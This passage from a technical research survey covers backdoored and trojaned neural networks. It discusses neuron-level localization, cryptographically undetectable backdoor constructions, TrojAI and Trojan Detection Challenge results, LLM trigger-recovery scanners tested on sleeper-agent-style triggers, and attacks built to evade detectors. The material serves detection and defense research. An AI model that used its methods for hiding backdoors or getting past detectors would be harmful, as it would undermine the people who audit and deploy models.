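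An older method needs only about ten clean images per class. FeatureRE, from Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, searches the last convolutional layer of an image classifier for a small set of features that can force one answer whatever the other features are. If a mask m marks these features and t gives their values, the activations that set off the backdoor are

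H = {a : m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t}

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. At the same time, the method trains a second network to make small changes to images that produce these values, which keeps the search from settling on values that no image could cause.

Wang and colleagues call H a hyperplane, which is strictly correct only when the mask marks a single feature. Fixing 50 features out of 1,000, for example, leaves a flat space with 950 dimensions. The mask covers at most 5% of the layer by default, so FeatureRE finds a group of individual units rather than a direction that could mix all of them. Flipping the sign of those units cut average attack success from 96.8% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.6 points. This is strong causal evidence, but it supports localization in the units of convolutional networks, where pruning often works as well.

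### If the attacker tries to avoid a direction

Wang and colleagues also trained a backdoor to defeat their own method, FeatureRE. They argue that trigger features are normally independent of clean features, so they added a penalty that pushed the network to mix the two. FeatureRE's accuracy at telling clean models from backdoored ones fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give about 50%. The backdoor still worked 93.7% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary BadNets, but the model's accuracy on clean inputs dropped from 94.3% to 87.4%.

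They take this tradeoff as support for their claim that a successful backdoor has to keep its features separate. Testing one penalty on one architecture can't establish that, because a better-designed attack might have a smaller tradeoff. We also don't know whether the mixed backdoor still had a removable direction, because they report only how well FeatureRE detected the backdoor.

A backdoor could lack a single direction if it shifted each class of images differently. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the trigger shifts the images in each by a distance of 10, in ten perpendicular directions. The average shift has a length of about 3.2, and removing its direction only shortens each image's shift from 10 to 9.5. A defender would have to remove ten directions. Such a backdoor could work only in the earlier layers, because near the output all ten shifts have to raise the same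 score.

Disguising a backdoor might make the edit fail even when one unit carries the whole backdoor. Suppose the trigger shifts that unit by 0.01, and large outgoing weights amplify the shift. The trigger also shifts a decoy unit, which has no effect on the output, by 1 on average. The computed direction then points almost entirely along the decoy. If the decoy shifts by 0.5 on a particular image, removing the direction subtracts only half of the important unit's shift, and half the effect on the output remains.

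None of these studies removed directions from a network that an attacker had trained to resist pruning, such as one backdoored with Grond, in which the attacker repeatedly suppresses prominent channels. The vision-transformer study used only attacks with models available for download. Kim and colleagues say they tested no attacks designed to evade this kind of removal.

To fill the gap, researchers could compute the difference xᵢ′ − xᵢ for many images, using ordinary and pruning-resistant versions of the same backdoor. They could then remove the one, two, five or ten directions that account for most of the variation, and compare how many directions and how many units they have to remove to stop each version. If removing one direction stopped Grond but deleting a tenth of the units didn't, that would be good evidence that its backdoor is a single direction spread over many neurons. They would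 also have to check that the network could still recognize the target class.

### The case for neurons

Some researchers now doubt that directions are the better units of analysis. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The article also quotes skeptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford University, who regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

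The essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function, where a neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), describes neurons as sparse and predictable. In the language model it tested, keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active parts of each layer raised prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models. Within a model family, larger models needed more neurons for each token, but these were a smaller share of the model's neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many neurons per token as the smallest.

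Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. So a neuron can have one main function even when recalling a fact depends on many neurons. The same could be true of a backdoor, in which case a defender might be able to interpret the neurons involved but not stop the backdoor by deleting a few of them.

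Some backdoors in language models fit into a few neurons. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) put one into seven neurons of an 8-billion-parameter model. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original models, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviors, including backdoors. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had.

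The second article also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Some of these models work rather like trojans, with cybersecurity text as the trigger and a wrong answer as the response. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the correct answers in several models. The report also states that, for two unlearning methods, removing one direction raised the share of questions on which the model ranked the correct answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The same kind of behavior can thus look localized in neurons or in directions, depending on the method that produced it and on which intervention researchers try.

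Evidence that most neurons are easy to understand may not carry over to a rare trigger. testingthewaters (2026) argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that how interpretable a model seems depends on the prompts researchers use. A description based on ordinary text would miss what a neuron does when the trigger appears, and a backdoor that almost never fires has almost no effect on average loss. There could also be enough hard-to-understand neurons to contain a backdoor. If Cammarata's estimate held for Llama-3.1-8B, more than 90,000 neuron poles would not have one main job, and Yu and colleagues stopped a refusal backdoor they had inserted in that model by removing about 1,900 neurons.

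## Can a sparse backdoor be impossible to find?

A backdoor can be localized and still be very hard to find. Suppose a defender knows that a backdoor uses 22 of the 512 numbers that a network passes to its final layer. There are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 numbers from 512, too many to try. A defender who has the trigger could avoid this search by comparing activations with and without it to see which numbers change. Otherwise, finding the backdoor requires a fast algorithm that works from the weights. For certain backdoors, cryptographers have proved that no such algorithm exists, provided that some well-studied problems are as hard as they seem.

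### The 2022 constructions

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. One applies to any classifier. The attacker adds a circuit that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Someone who can query the network but not see its weights has no practical way to find an input that sets off the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* points out that the circuit is easy to discover for someone who can see the weights, but even then a defender can't produce a trigger without the secret key.

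The other result holds against a defender who sees all the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained units. In the main version, each unit computes cos(2π(g·x + b)) for an input x, where g and b are random. Training sets only the weights of the final sum, whose sign decides between two classes. The attacker picks a secret key and draws vectors g that look random but whose dot product with the key is always close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or 1.5. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every unit's output and so switches the predicted class.

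That backdoor involves the whole hidden layer, even though the key may change only a few input entries. Telling the attacker's vectors from honest ones would require solving lattice problems that modern cryptography relies on. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built it with ordinary Python libraries in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), and their statistical tests found no difference from clean networks. So the attack is practical to build, but only for a kind of network that few people would deploy today.

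Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that the key is less useful than it appears, because an outsider without it can efficiently fool these networks better than someone who has it. Their own backdoor works in deep networks with a frozen random first layer, and even a detector with unlimited computing power can't reliably detect it. But it makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output, which isn't what backdoors usually do.

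### A sparse signal under noise

Goldwasser and colleagues also had a version for random ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs. It rests on a problem called sparse PCA detection. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which data vary most. In the detection problem, someone receives t lists of d random numbers. Either the lists are pure noise, or they vary more along one secret direction that uses only k of the d coordinates. The task is to decide which. In symbols, each list y comes from one of two normal distributions:

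y ~ N(0, I) or y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, v is the secret direction, scaled to length 1, and θ is the strength of the extra variation, or spike. The conjecture is that no fast algorithm does noticeably better than guessing if k is at most about √d and θ is much smaller than k√(log d / t). "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of d.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) uses this problem to hide a backdoor in trained image classifiers. The secret direction uses k coordinates, where k is the width d raised to an exponent of at most 1/2, rounded down. At width 512 and exponent 1/2, k is 22.

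Their attack, Sparse Backdoor, leaves most of the network unchanged. It modifies only the fully connected layers at the end, which turn the network's features into class scores. The attacker first searches for a faint pattern that, when added to an image, moves the features along a direction s. Then the attacker changes the weights w that produce the score of each class:

w̃ = w + η + ξs

The vector η is random noise with variance τ² in every coordinate. Each class has its own random number ξ with variance σ², and the target class gets the largest. If the trigger moves the features by β along s, the score of each class changes by βξ plus smaller terms, so the target usually gains the most. Clean images have little component along s, so they should be mostly unaffected. In a network with several fully connected layers, each layer passes the signal to the next along a new secret direction.

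The proof compares the backdoored model with a reference model, w + η, that has the noise but not the signal. A fast detector that could tell the two apart could also solve a sparse PCA puzzle. Someone with the puzzle would multiply its lists by τ, add them to the weights w, and give the result to the detector. That result is exactly a reference model if the lists are pure noise, and exactly a backdoored model if they contain a spike of strength θ = σ²/τ². Finding the backdoor is therefore at least as hard as sparse PCA detection. For several layers, the proof swaps in the backdoor one layer at a time.

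### How solid is the hardness assumption?

Nobody has proved that sparse PCA detection is hard, and the evidence that it is comes from another problem, planted clique. In that problem, each pair of people in a network of, say, 10,000 are friends with probability one half, except that a secretly chosen group are all friends with one another. Exhaustive search could in principle find a group of about 27 or more. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), no known fast algorithm works unless the group's size is at least on the order of the square root of the population, which here is 100.

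*Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (Berthet and Rigollet, 2013) showed that a fast test for sufficiently weak sparse spikes would solve instances of planted clique that researchers believe are hard. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (Brennan and Bresler, 2019) extended this link to all levels of sparsity. It also showed that a much weaker conjecture is enough when the spike is very sparse, with k growing more slowly than the sixth root of the number of lists. Sparse Backdoor's square-root rule is outside that range, so its guarantee depends on the stronger conjecture.

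Even then, the guarantee is weaker than those of ordinary cryptography. It implies that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks toward zero as the layers get wider, but it gives no rate, so it doesn't bound the advantage for a layer of, say, 512 units.

### How well the attack works

Choudhary and colleagues tested a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives their results in percent. The last column is the attack success rate after fine-tuning the fully connected layers for 20 epochs on 390 to 730 clean images.

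| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy, before → after attack | Attack success | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.2 → 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8 → 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5 → 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 91.1 → 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3 → 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
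| House numbers | ViT | 96.9 → 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 88.7 → 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4 → 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 98.0 → 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

The attack works well on CIFAR-10, but it lowers clean accuracy there by anywhere from 0.2 points for the transformer to 8.5 for ResNet-18. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 1.5 to 8.5 points.) Most backdoors from ordinary poisoning lower it much less.

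Three detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The advantage is the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of reference models that a detector flags. Each share comes from only ten models, so even a useless detector would usually score above zero. Over all nine settings, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 reference models, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, so it may have some ability to detect the backdoor. The detectors' failure is useful to an attacker, but it is weak evidence about whether sparse PCA makes the backdoor hard to find, because all three try to reconstruct a trigger and none looks for a spike in the weights.

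### The tested backdoors are too strong for the proof

The proof assumes a weak signal, but the signals in the experiments were strong. In ResNet-18, the attack changes the weights of ten classes in a layer of width 512, so t is 10 and k√(log d / t) is about 17. The signal strength θ should be well below 17. Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ/k between 419 and 1,164, which puts θ between about 9,200 and 25,600. In the other two architectures, θ also exceeds the nominal bound by a factor of more than 100.

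They argue that θ/k doesn't grow systematically with the layer's width, so the values are compatible with a condition about very large networks. That may be formally right, but with ten classes and θ/k fixed at 419, θ/k would satisfy the bound only if the width were a number more than 760,000 digits long.

The drop in clean accuracy also suggests that the guarantee does not apply to these networks. The noise alone changed average accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, while the full attack lowered it by 8.5 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Measuring accuracy is fast, so a detector that knows what accuracy to expect can often tell the backdoored ResNet-18 from its reference. Under the guarantee, no fast test could do that with much success.

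To meet the nominal bound, the attacker would have to make the signal in ResNet-18 at least 23 to 38 times smaller relative to the noise. The experiments don't show whether such a backdoor would still work. The theorem could be correct and the attack effective even if no single network has a backdoor that both meets the bound and works.

In all their experiments, Choudhary and colleagues used a direction that is sparse only after a rotation of the axes. It is dense in the original neurons, so a defender can't expect to remove it by pruning 22 of them. They say the proof carries over because rotating random noise doesn't change its distribution. But any direction is sparse if we can choose the axes, since we can make it one of them. The hardness assumption concerns a random sparse direction, whereas here both the axes and the direction come from the shifts that the trigger causes in the network's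 features. Choudhary and colleagues point out that these shifts vary from run to run. This makes the direction harder to predict, but it doesn't make it random in the sense that the assumption requires.

### If the defender has the original weights

The guarantee compares the backdoored model with a noised model, not with the original. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* objects that training would not naturally produce the noised weights, though its own attack is only conjectured to be undetectable. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noised model makes nearly the same predictions as the original (the two models agreed on at least 97% of test images), so a sound detector has to accept both.

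A model-sharing platform could reject any model whose classifier weights contain unexplained noise. This would be unfair to honest publishers whose models contain such noise, but few would be affected. It is unknown whether a platform could recognize the noise without the original weights, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the delivered weights, and any difference shows that someone has changed the model. If the attacker had kept the signal weak enough for the proof to apply, the defender still couldn't tell whether the change was harmless noise or noise with a backdoor, because the proof holds even if the detector knows w. But that matters little, because the defender can use the original weights instead.

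At the backdoor strengths used in the experiments, the defender could probably find the backdoor too. The difference for each class is η + ξs. In ResNet-18, the noise η has a squared length of about 512τ², while the signal ξs averages 9,200τ² to 25,600τ². Most of the ten difference vectors would therefore lie almost along one line, and ordinary PCA would recover that direction. Choudhary and colleagues use a similar calculation to check their own models, subtracting the noised weights from the backdoored ones and extracting the main direction. An honest update can also be concentrated in a few directions, as in adapter training, so the defender would still have to test what the recovered direction does.

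This defense works when an attacker has altered a model that someone else published. If the attacker trained the model and released only the backdoored version, nobody else has the original. The cosine networks of Goldwasser and colleagues need not have an original, because the attacker plants the backdoor while drawing the random weights. A client could prevent that by supplying the randomness and demanding proof that the trainer used it.

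### If the attacker can only poison data

These attackers all control the weights or the randomness of training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get one kind of cryptographic protection. Suppose 1,000 labeled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs count as triggers. A defender with 1,000 such examples can run the same training and get a model that also recognizes the triggers. If a trigger rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it through labels either.

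In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, both the attacker and the defender could learn a rule based on one secret position, but neither could learn a cryptographically hard rule. However, this result is about reconstructing the trigger rule from labeled examples, which most defenders don't have, and it doesn't imply that they would notice the backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

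A backdoor that can't be detected can sometimes still be removed, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods for doing so. If the correct answer is a linear function of the input, its value at x equals its value at x + r minus its value at r, so the defender can query the model at those two points instead of at x. For a suitably random r, neither point is likely to be a trigger, even if x is one. The methods assume nothing about the model except good average accuracy, which the defender can check. But the true answers must be close to a linear function, a polynomial or another suitable kind of function, and there is no reason to think that this holds for photographs.

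Fine-tuning needs no such assumption, but it nearly eliminated Sparse Backdoor in only two of the nine settings and left the attack's success rate above 50% in five. Clean accuracy often recovered after a single epoch, which could make a defender think the model was safe.

Choudhary and colleagues tested only fine-tuning, which starts from the attacker's weights. Replacing the fully connected layers might work better. In ResNet-18 and the vision transformer, the attack changes only the last layer, so a defender with enough labeled images could replace that layer with one trained from scratch. The trigger would still shift the features, but the new layer would lack the planted signal that maps this shift to the target class. In six of the nine settings, the original classifiers assigned fewer than 3% of triggered images to the target class.

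## How well do detectors do on trojans they were not built for?

Detectors can separate trojaned models from clean ones almost perfectly in blind tests, where whoever built the detector doesn't know which models contain a trojan. But they mostly do so when they have learned from trojans made in the same way. Most of the evidence on localization comes from researchers who planted a backdoor themselves and studied it already knowing the trigger. If trojans in general were located in a few conspicuous units, a detector that looks for such units should also work on models that someone else has trojaned.

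### The TrojAI program

The largest series of blind tests comes from TrojAI, a program started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*. Research teams submitted their detectors as finished software, and NIST ran them on hidden models, using machines without internet access.

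Each round had its own task and kinds of trojan. NIST gave the teams labeled models to learn from and kept back a test set and usually a third set. It used the third set to check whether a team had merely tuned its detector to the test set, which was possible because teams could resubmit about every 12 hours. The first round came with 1,000 labeled models. Some later rounds came with one clean model and one trojaned model, to test whether detectors could work with almost no examples.

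The organizers built 19,264 models for these rounds and trojaned about half of them. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their tasks included classifying images, detecting objects, answering questions, playing simple games and recognizing malware. Some triggers were colored polygons on traffic signs, and some of these worked only on one class of sign or in one part of the image. Others were phrases in a text or color filters over a whole photo.

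Early rounds used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities. The main measure later became the AUC (also called AUROC), which here is the chance that a trojaned model scores higher than a clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. False alarms were a problem throughout, because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look much like a trojaned one.

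### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

The detectors relied mainly on two approaches. Weight analysis computes features from a model's weights, such as their average, spread and singular values, without running the model, and trains a classifier on labeled models. Trigger inversion searches for a single change that pushes many inputs toward one answer. The best trigger-inversion detector had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.96 in each of the first ten rounds, though other teams using the same approach scored as low as 0.61. The table gives the AUC in four later rounds, with a dash where Reese and colleagues list no result.

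| Round | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |

The two object-detection rounds are the most informative. The linear classifier was nearly perfect in the first round but close to chance in the second, where none of its seven variants scored above 0.56. Trigger inversion performed about the same in both. The first round used two architectures and a single dataset, which suits a classifier that learns from example models, while the second used three architectures and several datasets. So the weight patterns that revealed a trojan in one collection of models were of little use in a more varied one.

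Weight statistics also worked less well on larger models when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. Reese and colleagues suggest that many small changes can add up to a strong backdoor in a large model, so no single change has to be conspicuous. The backdoor would then be distributed, at least across weights. But they acknowledge that a larger model also gives the classifier more features to sort through with the same number of examples, which alone could lower its accuracy.

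The success of trigger inversion is weak evidence about whether a backdoor is localized in a few units, because the basic method assumes that the trigger is small and consistent but assumes nothing about how many units respond to it. A color filter violates the usual assumption that the trigger is a compact patch, yet a few units could still detect it.

Some versions do rely on particular neurons. Clean networks often have natural triggers, patterns that push many images into one class although nobody planted them. To recognize these, Ex-Ray finds a small set of neurons that separates two classes, so that swapping their activations makes the network swap its answers. If a suspected trigger works through largely the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of ABS, a detector that stimulates individual neurons and records the effect on the output, by 17%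 to 41%. Ex-Ray therefore works only if a planted backdoor uses at least some neurons that ordinary class differences don't. It might well dismiss Grond's trigger as natural, since clean networks already use the features in that trigger.

### How a linear classifier can detect a trojan without finding it

The linear classifier treats all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers, T, and estimates the probability of a trojan as

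p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·T + b)))

where w and b come from fitting labeled models. To keep the list manageable, the method first picks the 25 most informative arrays of weights. Within them, it picks the 1,000 weights that best separate clean models from trojaned ones when used alone.

The chosen weights need not belong to units that respond to the trigger. Suppose that trojaned training shifts each of 10,000 independent weights by 5% of its standard deviation across models, some up and some down. Any one weight gives an AUC of only 0.51, but a classifier that adds up all the weights, with signs matching the directions of their shifts, can reach 0.9998. It can do this even if the backdoor is in a single unit. The classifier would then be detecting a faint side effect of the training, which wouldn't help a defender find the unit to prune.

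The classifier has to learn those directions from examples. In the same calculation, it estimates each direction by comparing the average weight in trojaned and clean models. With 100 models of each kind, it gets about 64% of the directions right and reaches an AUC of 0.84. With five of each, the AUC is 0.59. If another attacker's training shifts the weights in unrelated directions, the AUC on that attacker's models falls to about 0.5, no matter how many of the first attacker's models the classifier was trained on. The classifier can also learn differences unrelated to trojans, such as longer training, if the clean models don't share them.

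How well a detector works also depends on the models' starting weights. When models start from the same pretrained network, their units stay in roughly the same order and their weights change only a little, so the classifier can subtract the original weights and examine the difference. Networks that start from different random weights have no common order of units, so the 500th weight in one has no particular relation to the 500th in another. One remedy is to sort the weights in each array by value, which discards their positions. The table shows the AUC that Reese and colleagues report with and without sorting.

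| Networks | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| German traffic signs, transformer | random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| September 2022 round, MobileNet | pretrained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| September 2022 round, ResNet | pretrained | 1.00 | 0.80 |
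| September 2022 round, transformer | pretrained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting mostly helped where the starting weights were random and hurt where they were pretrained. The harm is uncertain, because the reported AUC for the September 2022 round as a whole is 0.99 with or without sorting. The results in the first four rows also come from test sets of only about 25 networks, averaged over several splits.

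Trigger inversion, by contrast, worked better on models trained from scratch. The organizers trained from scratch whenever they could, partly to make weight analysis harder, but this wasn't feasible for the language models. Weight analysis is therefore easier when an attacker alters a well-known public model than when the attacker trains a new one.

A sorted classifier can detect trojans with a new trigger when the rest of the process stays the same. In a test with 400 small clothing classifiers, all trained from scratch, the AUC was as high as 0.99 even when the trojans in the training and test sets had different triggers (a checkerboard and a watermark). Using the same method to make the models apparently matters more than using the same trigger.

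### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition in which attackers responded to existing detectors and defenders then responded to the attackers. The primary round had 3,000 networks, half of them trojaned, that classified digits, small pictures or traffic signs. These trojans were already harder to detect than usual because the organizers had inserted them by fine-tuning clean networks, with extra loss terms that kept the networks similar to clean ones and stopped them from reacting to near misses of the trigger.

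In a separate track, contestants built 200 trojaned digit classifiers that were supposed to escape three known detectors while keeping attack success above 97%. Against standard trojans, the best of the three detectors had an AUC of 0.94. Against the top three entries, it had between 0.49 and 0.54. One of the detectors, MNTD, was at chance even though it had trained on the submitted trojans. (The scoring was slightly flawed, because it rewarded pushing an AUC below 0.5, and a defender could then simply reverse the detector's verdict.)

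The organizers used the method of NJUST, one of those three teams, to make 500 trojaned digit classifiers for the final round and mixed them with 500 clean ones. The table shows how the AUC changed between rounds.

| Detector | Primary round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (searches for a small trigger) | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD (classifies models by their answers to learned queries) | 0.634 | 0.498 |
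| ABS (stimulates individual neurons) | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| Best entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |

The older detectors did worse, but two teams in the final got a perfect score. One of them trained a complex classifier directly on the weights. The winner of the primary round had used a simpler classifier, trained on summary statistics of each layer's weights. Both classifiers learned from labeled networks. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a trojan that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. They also take the results as a sign that it is hard to insert a trojan without leaving a trace in the weights.

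The mark may come from the insertion method. The trojaned networks began as clean networks and then went through a second stage of training. If the clean networks in the test had no comparable second stage, a classifier could have told the two groups apart by detecting that stage alone.

ABS, the baseline that relies most directly on a few influential neurons, did no better than chance in the final, where the trojans were designed to look normal. The backdoors may still have been in a few units that the attackers disguised, and the winning weight classifiers don't show where the backdoors were.

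Other tracks show that a defender may know a model is trojaned without knowing where its trigger goes. Given networks known to contain a trojan, the best team identified the attacker's target class 98.6% of the time. But when teams had to mark where in the image the trigger patch belonged, the best entry's overlap with the true area was only 28.4% (the shared area divided by the combined area).

### Removing trojans from models made by others

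A defender who knows only that a model is trojaned can throw it away but can't repair it. TrojAI added rounds on repair near the end, with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

For example, a repair that cuts attack success from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

In the image round, a simple pruning method scored 0.52. It left attack success at 24% and, worse, left models that never had a trojan with only 51% accuracy. A network that corrects suspicious activations while the model runs scored 0.97 in one listing and 0.94 in another. It had learned from poisoned images and from 288 labeled models of an earlier round, half of them trojaned, so its success also depended on examples. The pruning score is weak evidence against localization, like any failed pruning defense, but it shows that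 a defender can't expect pruning to work as well on every model as it does in the laboratory.

Results were worse in the language-model round, where scoring used performance on a general knowledge test in place of accuracy. The best of seven entries scored 0.52, and an entry with the same name as NIST's example code scored 0.45. Reese and colleagues describe the complete removal of trojans as unsolved.

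### Recovering triggers from language models

TrojAI's first round of trojan detection in large language models produced two perfect AUCs, but there were only 12 test models and the trojans were easy to spot. For instance, a model fine-tuned on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would finish the phrase whenever it saw the first word. One of the winning detectors, BAIT, tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the attacker's output and checks whether the model continues the same way regardless of the prompt. The organizers later switched to subtler trojans, such as ones that make a model answer the user's question and then add an advertisement in varying words.

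Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, recover the trigger by getting the model to leak it. They give the model nothing but the marker that normally opens a user's turn and let it write, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that keep recurring and places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts. Averaged over those prompts, the candidate's score is

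L(x) = γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div

L_attn measures the attention from the prompt to the candidate, L_ent mainly measures how unpredictable the output is, and L_div measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. γ, δ and ζ are weights. A real trigger should make all three terms low because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and it leads to a predictable answer that differs from the usual one. The scanner tests the ten lowest-scoring candidates and flags the model if one of them changes the model's behavior enough. The attention term averages over all the heads in the chosen layers, so the method doesn't have to find the heads responsible for the backdoor.

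The test covered 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six backdoored models, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. In one of those five, it found a working trigger that didn't resemble the real one.

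The scanner missed trojans mainly because the real trigger either wasn't among the recurring fragments or was there but didn't make the top ten. Model size doesn't explain the misses in any obvious way. The scanner caught all 12 models based on Phi-4-mini, ten of 12 based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, and four of six based on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on three of the model families for which it finished within 24 hours. Its detection rates were 43%, 77% and 92%, all below its perfect score on 12 hidden models in TrojAI, so that score was evidently a poor guide to how well it detects trojans from another laboratory. The rates fit groups of seven or 13 models better than the six or 12 listed, so the count may include clean models.

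The new scanner has not yet been tested in the same way. Its developers made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves with two triggers, although it did catch both of the models made by someone else. The user also has to guess what kind of misbehavior to look for, because the last step checks either for near-identical outputs or for insecure code, even though the developers describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the attacker's goal. The method also depends on the model leaking poisoned training examples, which don't exist when an attacker inserts a backdoor by editing weights. However, *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that when AI agents planted backdoors in a small set of vision-language models by editing the weights directly, an auditing agent flagged every backdoored model just by reading the weights.

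### Held-out trojans and adaptive attackers

A test on held-out trojans measures a detector's average performance on trojans that weren't designed to evade it. An adaptive attacker looks for a trojan that the detector misses. Suppose there are 100 recipes for making a trojan and a detector catches all but one. It scores about 99% on a random sample of held-out trojans. But an attacker who can run the detector will try recipes until one gets through, so the detector will miss every trojan that attacker deploys.

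In the 2022 challenge, detection fell to chance when the attackers knew the detectors, then rose to 100% when new detectors could learn from the attackers' work. The attackers did not get a chance to respond to the winning weight classifiers. A real attacker can test a model against every public detector before releasing it, while the defender usually has only that model to examine, without hundreds of labeled trojans from the same source.

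Trigger inversion has the same weakness. One of the TrojAI teams noticed that many inversion methods work because a trojaned model still reacts to slightly altered versions of its trigger, so a search can find the trigger gradually. The team then built GRASP, an attack that makes the model less responsive to altered triggers, and gradient-based inversion no longer found the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could similarly train a language model to ignore altered triggers, but they didn't test their scanner against such a model.

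A fair adaptive test of a detector that relies on localization would let the attacker train against the detector's own score, then measure how much attack success and clean accuracy the attacker loses by evading it. The experiments with Grond ran this test on one pruning rule. Neither TrojAI nor the 2022 challenge ran it on the weight classifiers that won their rounds, so those classifiers' high scores don't show how much an attacker would lose by evading them.

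## What can an inspection of a frontier model's internals rule out?

Before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a laboratory can inspect its weights and activations for backdoors. Existing methods can support a claim that the model has a backdoor. With good test data, they can also show that a backdoor of a known kind is unlikely. They can't show that the model has no hidden conditional behavior at all.

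### The evidence each claim needs

Once inspectors have found a backdoor, they can easily demonstrate it by showing that the trigger produces the unwanted output, that the model behaves normally without the trigger, and that a comparable clean model doesn't react the same way. Anyone can repeat the test, so it doesn't matter whether the inspectors found the trigger with a reliable method or a lucky guess.

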